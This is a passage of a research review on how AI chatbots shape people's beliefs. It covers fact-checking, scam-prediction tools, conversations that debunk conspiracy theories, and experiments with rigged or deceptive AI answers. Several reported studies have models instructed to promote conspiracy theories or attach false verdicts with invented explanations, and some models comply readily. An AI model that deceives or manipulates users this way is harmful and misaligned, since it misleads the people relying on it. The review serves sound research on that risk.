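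Chatbots do better on established falsehoods. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines matters because many people would otherwise have used one. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of daily questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects, though some presented outdated rules as current.

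### Where the bots get their answers

Much of this accuracy depends on fact-checking that people have already done. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots changed a wrong answer to a right one after Full Fact published its article, often citing it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same pattern during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. Grok missed some manipulated images, but it answered other questions correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Published corrections don't always change a chatbot's answer, however. Grok continued to describe a fabricated image of people forming a human chain around a power plant in Iran as genuine after Full Fact had debunked it.

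AI fact-checking may also be leading people to write fewer corrections. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that used the three months before Grok arrived on X to project how much people would have contributed to Community Notes without it. After Grok arrived, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Some other change at the same time may have contributed to the drop, and Community Notes was already declining slowly.

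People could understandably prefer Grok to community notes because it is faster. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok typically replied within a minute, while half of the questioned posts that eventually displayed a community note still had none seven hours after the first request to Grok. During those hours, Grok's answer may be the only verdict under a post, just when Grok has the least reliable information to draw on. Anyone who spreads a false story about a breaking event benefits from that delay, even without trying to influence Grok.

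## Scam warnings and conversations about conspiracy theories

Scams and conspiracy theories should be easier for an AI to judge than breaking news. Most scammers reuse scripts that have worked before, and people have published evidence about the moon landings for more than fifty years. Experiments on these two subjects provide the strongest evidence that AI help makes people harder to deceive.

### How the scam warnings work

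Two research teams have designed systems that predict what a scammer would say next. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes one for messaging apps. A language model reads the chat and writes the reply a scammer would probably send. Only the user sees this prediction, along with a score for how likely the chat is to be a scam. If the other person then sends much the same message, the user has good reason to suspect a scam. In a genuine chat, the prediction should look absurd, such as a request for a processing fee from a friend who is arranging dinner.

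*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the Korean National Police Agency, that does something similar for phone calls. The team trained its model on 571 cases in which scammers had posed as prosecutors. These calls follow a fairly fixed order. The caller presents a made-up case, claims that the victim's bank accounts are involved, sets up a "recorded investigation", asks for bank details and finally threatens a summons. The model reads a transcript of the call so far, infers the caller's current aim and predicts the caller's next line. For example, after the caller asks whether the victim has ever lost a wallet or ID card, the model predicts that he will say he needs to find out whether the victim sold the account or had their identity stolen.

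A prediction of what the caller will say next is easier for the user to check than a plain verdict, because the user only has to keep listening. This is useful because scammers prepare for warnings. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who responds to a "fake prosecutor" alert by producing forged court documents. He would find it harder to explain how an app predicted what he was about to say.

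### Do people spot more scams?

Tan and colleagues showed 78 volunteers eight chats, four of them scams and four genuine chats written to resemble scams. The 36 people who judged the chats alone got 89.6% right, while the 42 who saw the scores and predictions got 95.2% right. The assisted group missed 3% of the scams, compared with 12% for the unassisted group, and mistook 6.5% of the genuine chats for scams, compared with 9%. Since both error rates were lower, the help improved people's discernment and didn't just make them more suspicious.

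Most of this improvement came from a single chat about a fake job, which 64% of the unaided group recognised as a scam, compared with 95% of the assisted group. Adjusting for differences between the groups, such as age, shrinks the gap from 31 points to about 23. Unaided participants recognised each of the other three scams at least 94% of the time. Help is plausibly most useful where people do badly alone, but one fake job offer is weak evidence for that.

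A bigger limitation is that the researchers, rather than an AI, scored these chats, and they knew which ones were scams. They produced the predictions by having ChatGPT reword the scammer's actual next message. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a perfect detector. In a second test, the same volunteers judged eight more chats, and the assisted group saw a verdict with reasons from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The unaided group got 95.1% right and the assisted group 93.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. There was little room to improve on 95%, but the result is still disappointing because the second test is closer to what happens when someone pastes a message into a chatbot.

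Tan and colleagues also report that participants under 25 were the worst at spotting the job scam and valued the AI's help least, perhaps because they were overconfident. The claim about spotting the scam is plausible but uncertain. The claim about valuing the help is based on almost no data, because the paper's regression figures imply that the assisted group included only one person under 25. This person identified the job scam correctly and rated the AI's predictions unhelpful for that chat but helpful for the other three scams.

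The ScriptMind experiment had 90 participants in South Korea, who listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. The researchers told them that the caller might be genuine. A third of them got no warning, and a third got one warning when the caller asked for bank details. The rest saw predicted lines throughout the call, with the police agency's logo and a message that this was a scam. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer), with 4 meaning "not sure". The average ratings were as follows:

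| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Continuous predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Accusation | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| "Recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Request for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Threat of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages, when the unwarned participants became less suspicious than the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that continuous predictions work better than a single warning. But the continuous-prediction and single-warning groups were only 0.27 and 0.10 points apart in those two stages, so one well-timed warning may provide most of the benefit. The researchers found no significant benefit from the single warning, but they averaged over the whole call, including three stages before the warning appeared.

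The third stage is the most worrying because people looking at a police warning that the call was a scam averaged only 4.63, not far above "not sure".

The experiment didn't include a genuine call as a comparison, so it can't show that the warnings made anyone better at telling scam calls from genuine ones. Participants also saw only predictions that the researchers had judged accurate.

### False alarms

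People may learn to ignore a detector that flags too many genuine messages. Kim and colleagues tested several models on equal numbers of scam calls and genuine calls in which a police officer asks someone to come to the station. Their best model wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine calls. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged about 20%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged about two thirds. Both date from 2024, and the ScriptMind model had the advantage of being trained on genuine police calls of the same kind.

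In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) reduced their detector's false-alarm rate from 17.2% to 3.5% by having it retrieve confirmed scam messages and company policies before making a judgment.

Predicted replies can cause false alarms too. Tan and colleagues trained a model to predict replies and tested it on chats from 20 volunteers. Its scam-like replies fitted 14 of 16 real scam chats, but also 4 of 14 normal ones, where they should have looked out of place.

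If one call in a hundred were a scam, a detector that caught nearly every scam but also flagged 2% of legitimate calls would give about two false warnings for every correct one. Tan and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, because a false alarm is an inconvenience while a scam can cost someone their savings. But their argument only works as long as people keep taking the warnings seriously.

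### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Scam warnings reach people while someone is trying to deceive them. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have studied whether AI can help people who already hold a false belief. In their experiments, each participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains why. An AI model summarizes this in one statement, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then briefly discusses the theory with a model instructed to argue against it, and rates the statement again.

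Their first two experiments, published in 2024, included more than 2,000 people. The effects were unusually large for a correction and lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new studies that repeated the procedure with 2,193 people. In the second, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

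About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the people who discussed something else. That is a large change for one conversation, but the average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

### Why the conversations work

In the first of the two new studies, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9 to 14 points when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. Each version had too few participants to rule out modest differences between versions.

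Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change that clearly mattered. Belief then fell by just 3.8 points, making the effect about two thirds smaller. The AI still told people that their theory was false, and it often appealed to their feelings, for example by asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. Perhaps an AI's opinion, given without reasons, lowers belief by roughly 3.8 points.

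These results suggest that participants weren't simply deferring to the AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Just the Facts* reports that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust shifted their beliefs by about 11 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* extends the main result to conspiracy theories about health.

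The participants hadn't asked for a verdict, so they weren't quite delegating evaluation to the AI. A single message tailored to the person's belief is closer to what a user gets by asking a chatbot once, and it had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. That is encouraging for ordinary use as long as the answer includes evidence, though many of Grok's answers on X include none.

### The same method can strengthen false beliefs

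People in these conversations respond to evidence, but they usually can't check it while they are chatting. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore tested the method in both directions. Nearly 4,000 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then talked to a model that the researchers had told to argue either against it or for it. Except in the third row of the table, the models had permission to lie. Belief changed by the following number of points:

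| Model | Told to argue against | Told to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, participants even rated its arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and considered it about equally unbiased in both cases.

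Some results were more encouraging. GPT-5.2, another model in the study, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, people believed the theory less than they had at the start after the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, though outside an experiment people may never learn they were deceived. People were also more careful about what they would repeat. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by 9 points at most.

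Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the harm by roughly two thirds and kept most of the benefit. Some harm remained because a model can mislead people with true statements, like those about food banks and charity bosses in Focaldata's example. The approach also helps only if the people who write the assistant's instructions want it to be accurate.

### What if the assistant isn't honest?

These encouraging results come from experiments in which the researchers made sure the assistant would help the user. Tan and colleagues gave it perfect scores, Kim and colleagues selected its accurate predictions, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand told it to argue against theories that were mostly false. The experiments therefore measure only how well people do when the assistant is right.

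I think this objection limits the results, but they still matter. For many questions, it is realistic to assume an honest assistant. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, only 4.5% of the claims it used were false, even though it was allowed to invent evidence. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether the moon landings were faked will probably get a good answer, and may well hold fewer false beliefs afterwards. But this protection depends on who controls the assistant, since the same model followed instructions to promote conspiracy theories 97% of the time.

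### Are people better at judging the next claim?

The two-month follow-up measured belief in the theory each person had discussed. A lasting correction is valuable, but someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may be just as likely as before to fall for another hoax.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories the conversation hadn't covered fell when the AI argued against the chosen theory and rose when the AI argued for it. This looks more like a change in how plausible conspiracies seem in general than an improvement in judgement. Someone with better judgement would reject the false theories and still believe in the conspiracies that really happened.

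The scam systems might teach people more, since users see a scammer's script unfold and can recognise it next time. Both teams hope for this, but they tested people only while the help was on the screen. Someone who has learned the fake prosecutor's script may still not recognise a fake job offer. The four-week study of news judgements also showed that good results with help aren't evidence of learning.

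## Reasoning puzzles answered with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people cope with an assistant's mistakes by controlling when it made them. Their chatbot secretly gave wrong answers to about half the puzzles people asked it about. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance), covering 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. People who consulted the chatbot usually accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

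### The puzzles and the rigged chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people stop to question their first thought. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked how much the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents. Levy (2022) explains in *What does the CRT measure?* that 10 cents is tempting because $1.10 minus $1 is 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Even students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged only 2.18 out of 3 on the original test.

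Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven reworded puzzles of this kind. A chat window running GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle, and people could use it or ignore it. They could ask it anything, but hidden instructions controlled what it told them about the puzzle. It gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation and equal confidence. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, these answers would be 5 cents and 10 cents.

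Outside the laboratory, chatbots probably make more mistakes on difficult questions, which people would often get wrong anyway. In this experiment, the choice of which questions the chatbot got wrong was random, so any difference in people's accuracy must come from the chatbot. Its wrong answers were also tempting, like a deceiver's, but participants could check them with simple arithmetic, which victims of deception can rarely do.

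### How often people followed it

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. The second group consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Shaw and Nave's abstract gives these changes as +25 and −15 percentage points, though the drop is closer to 14.

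These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so they understate its effect on those who did. People who asked the chatbot solved about 93% of the puzzles when its answer was right and at most 20% when it was wrong. Given the overall averages, people who didn't ask must have solved about 45%, nearly the same as the group without a chatbot. So people apparently didn't save the chatbot for the puzzles they would have got wrong, which would have been hard to do because the wrong answer to this kind of puzzle feels right.

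Participants rated their confidence once, after the last puzzle, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%, but confidence rose more than twice as much.

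### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for six puzzles and worked alone on one. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle people did alone, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the six with the chatbot.

Under a time limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people working alone solved with unlimited time. But across the three experiments, the time limit reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both for people working alone and for people with an accurate chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot buffers the effect of time pressure, but these averages show no such buffering, perhaps because asking the chatbot a question also takes time.

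When the chatbot was wrong, frequent users under the time limit solved only 12.1% of the puzzles. This is a concern for people who use chatbots to check for scams, since scammers often rush their victims.

### Payment and feedback

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

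The table shows the share of puzzles people solved. The last column uses the earlier break-even formula to calculate how often the chatbot must be right for access to it to help.

| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

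Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every column, but most on the puzzle people did alone. The motivated group therefore had less to gain from a right chatbot answer and more to lose from a wrong one. When the chatbot was right half the time, this group solved 63.3% of the puzzles, about the same as without it. The break-even point of 53% is approximate because each person did only one puzzle unaided.

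Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Payment gives people a reason to check the chatbot's answers, while feedback can also teach them that it makes mistakes.

### Who resisted the wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Across the three experiments, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had over four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have trusted AI more because the chatbot had just seemed helpful.

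People tended to be more resistant if they scored higher on fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, or on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. The researchers measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute test. The same odds were 63% lower for people one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence and 54% lower for people that far above average in need for cognition. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but they weren't reliably better at rejecting wrong answers once they had seen them.

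In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, and its mistakes made no significant difference to their accuracy. Without a time limit, they solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Frequent users solved 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which averages out to about the same. But if the chatbot had been right nine times in ten, frequent users would have solved about 74%, and avoiding it would have been a poor strategy.

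### Is this "cognitive surrender"?

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, fast and intuitive, and System 2, slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning done by an AI. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning about the whole, like an accountant using a calculator.

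Surrender and offloading differ in what a person is thinking, but Shaw and Nave infer which one occurred from the person's final answer. In cases where someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. With payment and feedback, the share counted as surrender fell to 57.9%.

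Someone might work on the bat-and-ball puzzle for a minute, arrive at the wrong answer of 10 cents and ask the chatbot, which agrees. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender, even though the person thought about the puzzle and would have been wrong without the chatbot. Such cases could be common. In the first experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, probably mostly by giving the tempting answer. People who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 80% of the time. If they would have been wrong 54% of the time on their own, the chatbot caused only about a third of the mistakes that count as surrender.

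The offloading category is odd too. A person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone hasn't offloaded the reasoning to anything.

The results show overreliance in the broad sense. They also show commission errors, because the puzzle itself contained the evidence that the answer was wrong. To show surrender, the researchers would need to know what people did before accepting an answer, for example by asking them to write down their own solution before opening the chat.

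### The case that following the chatbot was reasonable

Even people who accepted the answers without thinking may have had good reason to. The argument goes like this:

1. People know from experience that chatbots are usually right.
2. Shaw and Nave made this one wrong about half the time and didn't tell the participants.
3. It is reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, especially if it is right more often than you are.
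4. So the people who followed the wrong answers acted reasonably, given what they knew.

The first premise is plausible for short puzzles with definite answers, and Shaw and Nave describe well-trained AI as highly accurate on structured tasks. But they measured people's general trust in AI, not how often people expected this chatbot to be right.

The second premise is true, but the secrecy may matter less than it seems. The students in the flight simulator knew the computer's messages could be wrong and still followed most of the wrong ones.

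Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument for it. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers outright, because mixing in your own weaker judgement lowers your accuracy. By this argument, someone who expects to solve 46% of the puzzles alone, and expects the chatbot to solve 90%, should copy its answers.

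In Shaw and Nave's results, access to the chatbot added 25 points when it was right and took away 15 when it was wrong. If p is how often it is right, the gains and losses balance when 25p = 15(1 − p), or p = 37.5%. Access therefore helps on average if the chatbot is right more often than that, and most people would expect a chatbot to do far better.

Lange thinks people should weigh an AI's verdict together with everything else they know, rather than let it completely replace their own reasons. In Lange's view, they should defer to the AI unless, for example, it keeps making mistakes or they have evidence it probably didn't consider. A participant who added up the prices and got $1.20 would have had conclusive evidence against the chatbot, so the question is whether people should have done that sum.

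In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw says the answers are fairly easy to verify. That is true of the bat-and-ball puzzle once someone has shown you how, but Levy cites an experiment in which people chose from four options that didn't include the tempting answer and still got 27% wrong. Levy also argues that low scores on the test can come from a reasonable habit of accepting what others seem to be telling us, since the puzzle's wording suggests the wrong answer. If so, participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments may have thought that the puzzle and the chatbot both suggested 10 cents.

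Checking also had little expected benefit. A participant who believed the chatbot was right 95% of the time would expect a perfect check to earn an extra 5% of 20 cents, or one cent, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, the same check was worth 10 cents, but participants could not have known that at the start.

### Does their confidence show otherwise?

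Shaw and Nave partly accept this objection. They write that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and Shaw says in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the key issue is calibration. They would answer the objection by saying that people weren't calibrated. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Their average confidence was also higher with the chatbot (82.2) than on the puzzle they did alone (77.5). People who were keeping track of the chatbot's reliability should have been less sure of the answers it got wrong.

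People's high confidence after the chatbot's errors shows that they usually didn't notice the mistakes, but it doesn't show that they were unreasonable. A reasonable person who believed, based on false information, that the chatbot was right 95% of the time, and who couldn't tell which answers were wrong, would be equally confident in all of them.

Feedback that should have corrected that information made people more selective, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They had little time to learn, though, because someone who consulted the chatbot on three puzzles would typically have seen it make one or two mistakes, which isn't much evidence against months of good experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests whether people learn more from feedback over several rounds.

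Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) provide better evidence against the objection in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, that a chatbot nearly always got wrong. When participants had no incentive to answer correctly, those with the chatbot got 9.2% right and almost never answered "I don't know", while those without it got 27.5% right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with the chatbot and 29.6 without it.

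Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot can't be sensible delegation, because its advice was almost always wrong. But their participants didn't know that either, so the same objection applies. The results when money was at stake are harder to explain as sensible delegation. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for admitting they didn't know. If they had believed the chatbot was reliable, they should have consulted it at least as often as people did without money at stake. Instead, they consulted it less, on 4.9 of the six questions compared with 5.4 in one experiment and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the next. When the advice appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

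So at least some people had doubts about the chatbot that they ignored when mistakes carried no penalty, but most didn't doubt it enough. In the experiment that measured confidence, the payment rule implies that people with the chatbot lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

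## False verdicts that come with an explanation

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, so their experiments can't show how much the explanations added to its influence. An explanation might expose a wrong verdict or make it more convincing. To find out which, researchers have to compare people who see only the verdict with people who also see an explanation.

### Labels with and without reasons

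Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, studied the effect of false AI verdicts that come with an explanation on 1,192 Americans. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia statements. Each person rated 20 items from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating.

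Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others saw the label followed by an explanation. For everyone, about half the feedback was honest and half was deceptive, meaning that the researchers had deliberately attached the wrong verdict. Nobody learned until the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because..." and "This is false because..." for the same item. For a true headline reporting that Joe Biden had visited American troops in Poland, the honest explanation was "Biden was in Poland in March" and the deceptive one was "Biden has never visited troops in Poland."

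The published version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, covers only the 589 people who rated headlines. Its regression gives these average ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
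| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

The gap in the last column measures discernment. A deceptive label nearly eliminated the gap, and a deceptive explanation reversed it, so people on average found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones.

Compared with honest labels, deceptive labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01 points. Both versions of the paper give the second figure as 1.72, but that is how much the gap in belief between true and false headlines shrank. With explanations instead of labels, the difference between honest and deceptive feedback was 0.32 points larger for false headlines and 0.40 points larger for true ones. Both versions give the figure for true headlines as 0.72, which is again the change in the gap.

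A bare label had about 70% of the effect of a label with an explanation, for both true and false headlines, so most of the damage came from the verdict itself. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, by contrast, removing the evidence made the AI about two thirds less persuasive. People who already believe a conspiracy theory presumably need reasons to change their minds, while many people have no firm opinion about a headline they have just read.

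Explanations also made honest verdicts more effective, widening the gap by 0.22 points, but they narrowed it by 0.50 points when the verdict was deceptive. On those figures, adding explanations improves discernment on average only if the assistant is right more than about 69% of the time. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to an assistant with a better or worse record. Many chatbots are right that often on ordinary questions, but no assistant is when an attacker controls the answer.

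For trivia, false labels moved people even further, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38, but explanations made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because they have less at stake. The explanations may also have added little to the labels. For example, for the true statement that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, the deceptive explanation simply gave a lower number, 44.

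### Were the lies more persuasive than the truth?

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, though they hadn't preregistered this comparison. Honest explanations moved people's ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.39 points, and deceptive ones moved them by 0.68. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. They think novelty and emotion may be responsible, since these seem to help false news spread.

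A less interesting possibility is that people's initial ratings are mostly on the correct side of the scale, which leaves a deceptive verdict more room to move them. Someone who rates a false headline 2 can move down by only one point if the AI correctly calls it false, but up by three points if the AI calls it true.

Working backwards from the final ratings, the average starting points were about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.25 for true ones, if nearly everyone who moved went towards the AI's verdict. That gives the following rough comparison:

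| Headline | AI's verdict | Room to move | Average movement | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" (honest) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False | "True" (deceptive) | 3.00 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True | "True" (honest) | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True | "False" (deceptive) | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |

For false headlines, the extra room to move accounts for the whole difference. Relative to how far they could move, people moved more in response to the honest explanations. For true headlines, the extra room accounts for only part of the difference, because people still moved more in response to the deceptive explanations by the same relative measure.

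The table also suggests that people may respond more strongly to "false" than to "true", whether or not the verdict is honest. An earlier pilot points the other way, though. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, had 128 people rate 14 headlines before and after an explanation. Their accuracy scores changed as follows:

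| Headlines | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53% | 84% | 42% |
| False | 63% | 79% | 26% |

In the pilot, the "true" verdicts had the larger effects. Averaged over both kinds of headline, honest and deceptive explanations each changed accuracy by about 24 points. Believing that the explanation came from an AI system rather than a human fact-checker made no significant difference.

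The evidence that lies are more persuasive than the truth is weak, but there is much better evidence that they are about as persuasive. Even that is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a false verdict by how convincing the reasons are.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Participants who did well on three reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem weren't significantly more resistant to deceptive labels or explanations. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence did resist the chatbot's mistakes better. But people can solve a puzzle using only the information in it, and they can't tell from a headline alone whether the Supreme Court really made a particular ruling.

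People who trusted AI less were harder to deceive. Each standard deviation of extra trust reduced the gap between true and false headlines by 0.45 points when the label was deceptive, but widened it by only 0.13 when the label was honest. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change how much trust mattered, so sceptics had no special protection against the explanations themselves.

But like Shaw and Nave, Danry and colleagues measured trust only after the task, and successful deception can itself produce trust. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people whom an AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory afterwards reported more trust in AI than those it had argued away from one.

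Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly less when they saw a deceptive label, but that most of this difference disappeared when they saw a deceptive explanation. In the regression, one standard deviation of extra self-rated knowledge went with 0.16 points less belief in a false headline with the label and 0.05 points less with the explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, perhaps because they are overconfident, but these people still didn't believe the false headlines more than everyone else did. Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a detailed explanation may have made some of them feel better informed than they were.

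### Can people catch a lie by checking the logic?

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be correct whenever the explanation is true. For example, one false headline was that Pfizer had confirmed that people vaccinated against COVID could harm the unvaccinated. The deceptive explanation was about vaccinated people spreading measles, so it is invalid because it wouldn't support the headline even if it were true.

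People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, according to the published version. This corrects the wording of the preprint, which states that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines but gives a negative coefficient (−0.35).

Deceptive explanations of false headlines were only slightly less persuasive when they were invalid. The regression estimate of average belief in false headlines was 2.58 with a valid deceptive explanation, 2.35 with an invalid one, and less than 1.8 with honest feedback. The published paper's discussion overstates this difference when it treats invalid explanations of false headlines as having no effect.

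There are also reasons to doubt that the logic caused the difference:

- The experiment had only 11 false headlines, and just four of them came with a valid deceptive explanation.
- Each headline had a single deceptive explanation, so the researchers never compared a valid and an invalid argument for the same claim. Some of the invalid arguments belonged to the wildest headlines, such as one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which people might have doubted anyway.
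- The regression table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, apparently including those from people who saw no explanation at all.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recommends teaching people logical thinking as a defence. This may well help against careless deception, but it wouldn't have helped in the experiment. The researchers had balanced their materials so that half of the 28 honest explanations for headlines were logically valid, and so were half of the 28 deceptive ones. A participant who accepted every valid argument and rejected every invalid one would have been right half the time.

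The explanations about Biden in Poland show why. The honest one is invalid, because Biden could have been in Poland without visiting any troops. The deceptive one is valid, because the headline would be false if Biden had never visited troops in Poland. People can check the logic to learn whether the reasons support the verdict, but not whether the reasons are true, and a deceiver can make up false reasons that support it.

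### What newer studies find

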